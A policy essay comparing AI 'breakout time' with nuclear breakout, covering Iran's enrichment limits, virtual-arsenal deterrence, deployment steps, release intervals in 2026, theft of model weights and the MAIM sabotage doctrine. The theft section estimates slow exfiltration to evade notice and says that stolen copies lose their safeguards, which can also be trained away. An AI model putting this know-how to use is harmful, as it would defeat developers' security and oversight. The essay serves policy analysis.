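Before the agreement, estimates of Iran's breakout time were about two to three months. The Obama administration claimed that the limits raised it to a year, and a rough calculation gives a similar figure. If each centrifuge did one unit of work a year, 5,060 of them would need about 12 months to do 5,000 units. At the lower rate of 0.75 units a year, they would need about 16 months. The permitted stock would shorten this a little, but the Arms Control Association said that stock was "not nearly enough for one nuclear weapon".

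These estimates cover only the uranium. Iran would still have had to turn it into metal and build a working device. The estimates also assume that Iran would use its declared plants, where inspectors would probably notice. Defense One adds that Iran would need much longer if it used only secret sites. JINSA thinks a breakout time below two months could leave the United States and its partners struggling to detect and respond to a dash for a bomb.

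President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Iran exceeded the limit on its stock the following summer and later enriched uranium to much higher levels with better centrifuges. In early 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in about 12 days (International Business Times' *Iran Can Make Material For One Nuclear Bomb In Just 12 Days*).

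Even if everyone had complied, the breakout time would have shrunk after 2026, when the limit on centrifuges was due to end. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Nuclear Deal in Charts, Assuming a Revived Nuclear Deal* criticises the agreement for limiting stocks far longer than enrichment capacity, because a country with enough centrifuges can quickly rebuild its stock. A law that made an AI company delete a model but let it keep its computers would have the same weakness.

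### Could the ability to rebuild deter?

Iran's rivals feared its ability to build a bomb quickly, but some advocates of disarmament have hoped that the same ability could keep the peace in a world without nuclear weapons. In *The Abolition* (1984), the American writer Jonathan Schell proposed that countries destroy their weapons but keep regulated preparations for making new ones. He argued that a country that cheated would gain nothing because the others would rebuild too, so "factory would deter factory" (quoted in Ford, *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, 2010).

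Christopher Ford, a former American arms-control official, finds an early form of this idea, known as a "virtual arsenal", in how the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have spread nuclear plants among countries. The political scientist Michael Mazarr later proposed a milder version, in which governments would keep their warheads but store them apart from the missiles, and could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks.

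Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, argues that the useful question about any country is how many weapons it could produce by what date. By that standard a country can "have" the bomb without owning one, much as Switzerland didn't really have an army but could have one tomorrow. The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs, but India, which has already made them, might take a few weeks or less. Schelling thought a world of such virtual arsenals would be more dangerous than the existing one.

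Schelling expected that if nuclear weapons were abolished, perhaps a dozen countries would have plans to rebuild them at a moment's notice and lists of their rivals' nuclear sites to attack. In a crisis, each would race to rebuild first, and the winner could bomb the others' factories or demand that they surrender. He allowed that rivals might instead agree to rearm together, up to a small deterrent each, under the inspections already in place for disarmament, but he thought the urge to strike first would dominate.

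Who is right depends partly on how long the first country to finish would be the only one with weapons. Suppose two rivals each need 12 weeks to build their first weapons, and the second starts 2 weeks after the first, when it notices what the first is doing. The first finishes in week 12 and the second in week 14, so cheating gains only a two-week lead. If the first country had secretly done two-thirds of the work beforehand, it would finish in week 4 and the second would still finish in week 14, a ten-week lead that might be enough to win a war.

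Schell's hope is fairly plausible in the first case, at least if the second country's factories could survive an attack. Schelling expected the second case. He pointed out that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his refrigerator's freezer compartment, and he thought any responsible government would hide some in case others did.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, answered him in the same issue of *Daedalus* with *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament* (2009). Sagan agreed that the ability to rearm could make a crisis worse, but he thought it could also calm one, because each country would know that if it rushed to rearm, others might do so too. He wanted enough monitoring that no country could start rearming unobserved. Monitoring would shorten the delay before a rival noticed, but it would do little about plutonium in a freezer.

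Michael Quinlan, a British defence official, objected that weaponless deterrence assumed a "worldwide and long-sighted wisdom" that nobody should count on. Sagan replied that a world with many nuclear-armed states would need that wisdom even more. The reply is fair, but Sagan was comparing disarmament with a future in which nuclear weapons have spread widely, while Schelling was comparing it with the present, in which relations among the main nuclear powers seemed to him quiet and worth preserving. Sagan has the better case if nuclear weapons are going to spread anyway.

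No group of nuclear powers has tried Schell's scheme, so there is little evidence. In his later essay *The Power of Abolition*, Schell conceded that if a country like Russia broke the agreement, the only way to stop it would be to return to nuclear weapons. But governments do treat production capacity as a partial substitute for stocks. Ford notes that the Obama administration planned to keep fewer spare warheads once American factories could respond faster.

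In 1993 India and Pakistan could both assemble nuclear weapons quickly but hadn't openly done so. James Woolsey, then director of the CIA, thought there was very little difference between having weapons assembled and being able to assemble them within a few days. A company with a finished but unreleased model is in a similar position if the remaining steps before release take only days.

### From finished weights to many users

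Once training ends, a developer that wants many people to use the model has roughly six things to do:

1. **Test it.** Staff and outside experts look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. This takes as long as the developer chooses.
2. **Prepare the software.** Engineers make the model run quickly and cheaply, which might take days or weeks. If staff are already using the model in-house, much of this is done.
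3. **Copy the weights.** A terabyte takes 80 seconds over a connection that carries 100 gigabits a second.
4. **Find computers.** A company can move chips from other work within hours or days, but a new data centre usually takes more than a year to build.
5. **Connect customers.** An established company already has an app, accounts and billing, so it can add a model to them quickly.
6. **Persuade people to use it.** Most organisations take months or years to change how they work.

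Only data-centre construction and user adoption are inherently slow. A company that wants to use the model itself doesn't need the last two steps, and it could skip the first if it were in a hurry. An attacker doesn't need widespread adoption either, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept.

### How many copies could a developer run?

The chips that trained a model can also run it, and they become available when training ends. Suppose a cluster spends 5 × 10^26 FLOP on a training run that lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. That is five times California's threshold. Suppose also that the finished model needs 2 × 10^12 FLOP to produce one token, and that each copy produces 50 tokens a second:

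5 × 10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP a second

5.8 × 10^19 ÷ (2 × 10^12) ≈ 2.9 × 10^7 tokens a second

2.9 × 10^7 ÷ 50 ≈ 580,000 copies

A figure of 2 × 10^12 operations per token would suit a model that uses about a trillion parameters for each token, at roughly two operations each. Fifty tokens a second is a little under 40 words a second, far faster than anyone types. The calculation also assumes that the developer uses the whole cluster to run the model, and that the chips do as much useful arithmetic when running a model as when training one.

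Neither of those last two assumptions is realistic. Chips process huge batches of text at once during training, but when the model is in use, each copy writes one token at a time, and the chips lose a lot of time fetching weights from memory. Each copy also needs memory for the document or code it is working on, so long tasks reduce the number of copies that fit. The developer also needs computing power for its customers, its next training run and the programs that monitor for misuse.

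If the chips did a tenth as much useful work and the developer could spare only a fifth of the cluster, it could run about 11,600 copies of Ferret. Both reductions are guesses, and a smaller or more efficient model would raise the number. Even so, if each copy needed ten hours to search a program for flaws, 11,600 copies could search nearly 28,000 programs in a day.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of a model that does world-class AI research at about 100 times human speed. They suggest that if the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. A shortage of computers probably wouldn't prevent that, but it is more doubtful whether anyone can build such a model.

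Nearly all the breakout time for an AI model therefore comes before training ends. An official who hears about this run on its first day has 100 days to act, while one who hears about it when it ends may have a few days at most. If the official orders the company to delete the weights but lets it keep the cluster, the company could train an equivalent model in another 100 days. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a run started a year later would take only about 33 days.

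### Release intervals in 2026

The table shows how long recent models took to go from first use by selected outsiders to wider release. These times give some idea of how long the last steps take.

| Model | Limited access | Wider release | Interval | Main reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | None; Fable 5, a later model with more safeguards, followed on 9 June | 63 days | Chosen: Anthropic feared cyberattacks |
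| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days | Chosen: the White House asked for it |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 8 September, on Amazon's cloud service | 5 days | Probably technical in part |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October, for developers and paying users | 13 days | Chosen: Google went on testing |

On 3 September, OpenAI said Astra would reach paying users "over the coming days" (quoted in Willison, *GPT‑6 Astra*, 2026). Five days later, Amazon was selling access too (AWS, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Computing power seems to have been short. Notebookcheck reports that customers who paid $100 a month could send Astra only 50 messages a week in the ordinary chat window, and that nobody could buy earlier access. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the cap, but a company with enough computing power to serve everyone would have little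 reason to turn away paying customers.

Google first gave Argon only to partners it had vetted through a programme called Fairwind, and announced no public release date (Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*). Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that Google continued testing the model during the two weeks before the wider release. CoinGape's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities* gives the exact date of that release.

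For an established company, the technical part of a release seems to take days. Companies or governments chose the longer waits. But four releases are a small sample, and the table leaves out everything that happened before outsiders got access. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* calls OpenAI's August pause in parts of its work on Astra possibly the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Engineers may have prepared for the launch during that pause, so five days may understate the technical work.

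Staff were using some of these models in the meantime, as Anthropic's staff were with Mythos Preview. When Google opened Argon to paying users, it reported that the model had led its internal AI agents to submit over 35 per cent more code. Some of that code was presumably submitted before most customers had access.

A rule that begins at release can still give officials time if it makes the company wait. A law could require 30 days between notice and release, for example, so that officials could test the model first. It could also require a waiting period before internal use. A law that only punishes misuse afterwards creates no such delay. Fast fielding is a much bigger problem if the company ignores the waiting period, because customers or staff may already have used the model at scale by the time officials find out.

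### Theft of weights

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids every rule on release, including any waiting period. In terms of the breakout formula, the developer has already done nearly all the work the thief would otherwise have to do. Copying a terabyte takes a little over two hours at a gigabit per second. A thief might send the data out at a hundredth of that speed to avoid notice, which would take about nine days. Developers can make theft harder by limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

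A thief also needs computers, but far fewer than the developer used for training. Scher and colleagues' estimates imply that one Nvidia H100 chip does about 10^15 operations a second. If each copy produces 50 tokens a second at 2 × 10^12 FLOP a token, that is enough for ten copies per chip, or one after the same tenfold reduction as before. The chips would have to work in groups, because the whole file doesn't fit on any one of them. A thousand H100s cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices and could run about 1,000 copies. A government could easily afford that, and a criminal group might be able to rent enough chips to run fewer copies.

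The thief's copies would also be less restricted than the ones customers use. Some safeguards are separate programs that run on the developer's machines, so the stolen copies would lack them. Others come from training, and the thief could remove them with further training. A head start for defenders, such as Project Glasswing, would be much less useful from the day of the theft.

Weights can spread quickly once they leave the developer's control. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA on a file-sharing network about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. A spy agency would probably keep a stolen model to itself, which would limit how many people could misuse it but also make the theft harder to detect.

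Ferret's list of 400 flaws could itself help a thief. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single undisclosed flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program, is enough to spy on most AI companies' projects. A thief who could read an employee's messages would need to take further steps to reach the weights, but a good list might include flaws that help with those too.

The security duties in EU and Californian law are therefore the existing rules that bear most directly on this danger.

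### Sabotage before the model is finished

If a model can do harm within days of being finished, a frightened rival has a reason to attack before the model is finished. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence on this incentive. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI when they wrote about the theory.

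Suppose one country is close to building superintelligence. If it loses control of the system, every other country is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate them. Other governments therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a country planning such a project should assume that rivals will disable it, and so should not start. They describe the possible attacks as a ladder, from least to most severe:

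1. Rivals spy on the developer's staff, messages and buildings.
2. They secretly interfere with training or steal the weights.
3. They openly use cyberattacks against data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. They bomb those data centres or power plants.
5. They attack many data centres at once, or threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the lower steps would usually be enough. Training runs often go wrong for no obvious reason, so a well-hidden attack could look like bad luck. They cite as a precedent Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. A country could try to bury its data centres, but construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars. They consider this arrangement the default already, but want governments to stabilise it by telling each other what would provoke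 each kind of attack, building large data centres far from cities, and accepting inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves ordinary customers.

This would in effect be a limit on accumulation that rivals enforce themselves, without a treaty. It has an advantage over a ban on use because it would act during training, when there is still time. It also deals with a weakness of voluntary halts, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to break such halts when nobody can check compliance.

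But a rival needs to know when to act. Analysts could estimate Iran's breakout time because they knew how much enrichment work a bomb took and roughly how fast Iran's centrifuges could do it. The same calculation is impossible for AI because nobody knows how much work remains before a model becomes superintelligent. A government that acts early will therefore attack projects that were never dangerous, but it may be too late if it waits for clear evidence. Spying would help, but even the developer may not know how much work remains.

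Sabotage also works much better against training than against a finished model. It can ruin a training run, but it leaves the methods and any older copies intact. Stuxnet reportedly destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran kept adding to its stock of enriched uranium. A determined developer would probably start again with better security.

Secrecy also makes deterrence difficult, because a threat deters only if the other side believes it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each country's readiness to attack must be common knowledge. An attack that looks like a software fault doesn't reveal that readiness. An open attack does, but it invites retaliation, perhaps from a country with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that governments can announce their general intentions and keep only their methods secret, as spy agencies often do.

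The comparison with the Cold War is also weaker than the name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, each side could leave the other's missiles alone because it could retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM requires each side to be ready to attack first. This is close to the nervous world Schelling described, in which every country keeps a list of its rivals' facilities and wonders whether to strike them in a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

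Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as temporary, and hope that fear of sabotage would push governments to accept inspections. But an actual attack can make a government less willing to accept them. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the international inspectors, who could then no longer verify where its most highly enriched uranium was.
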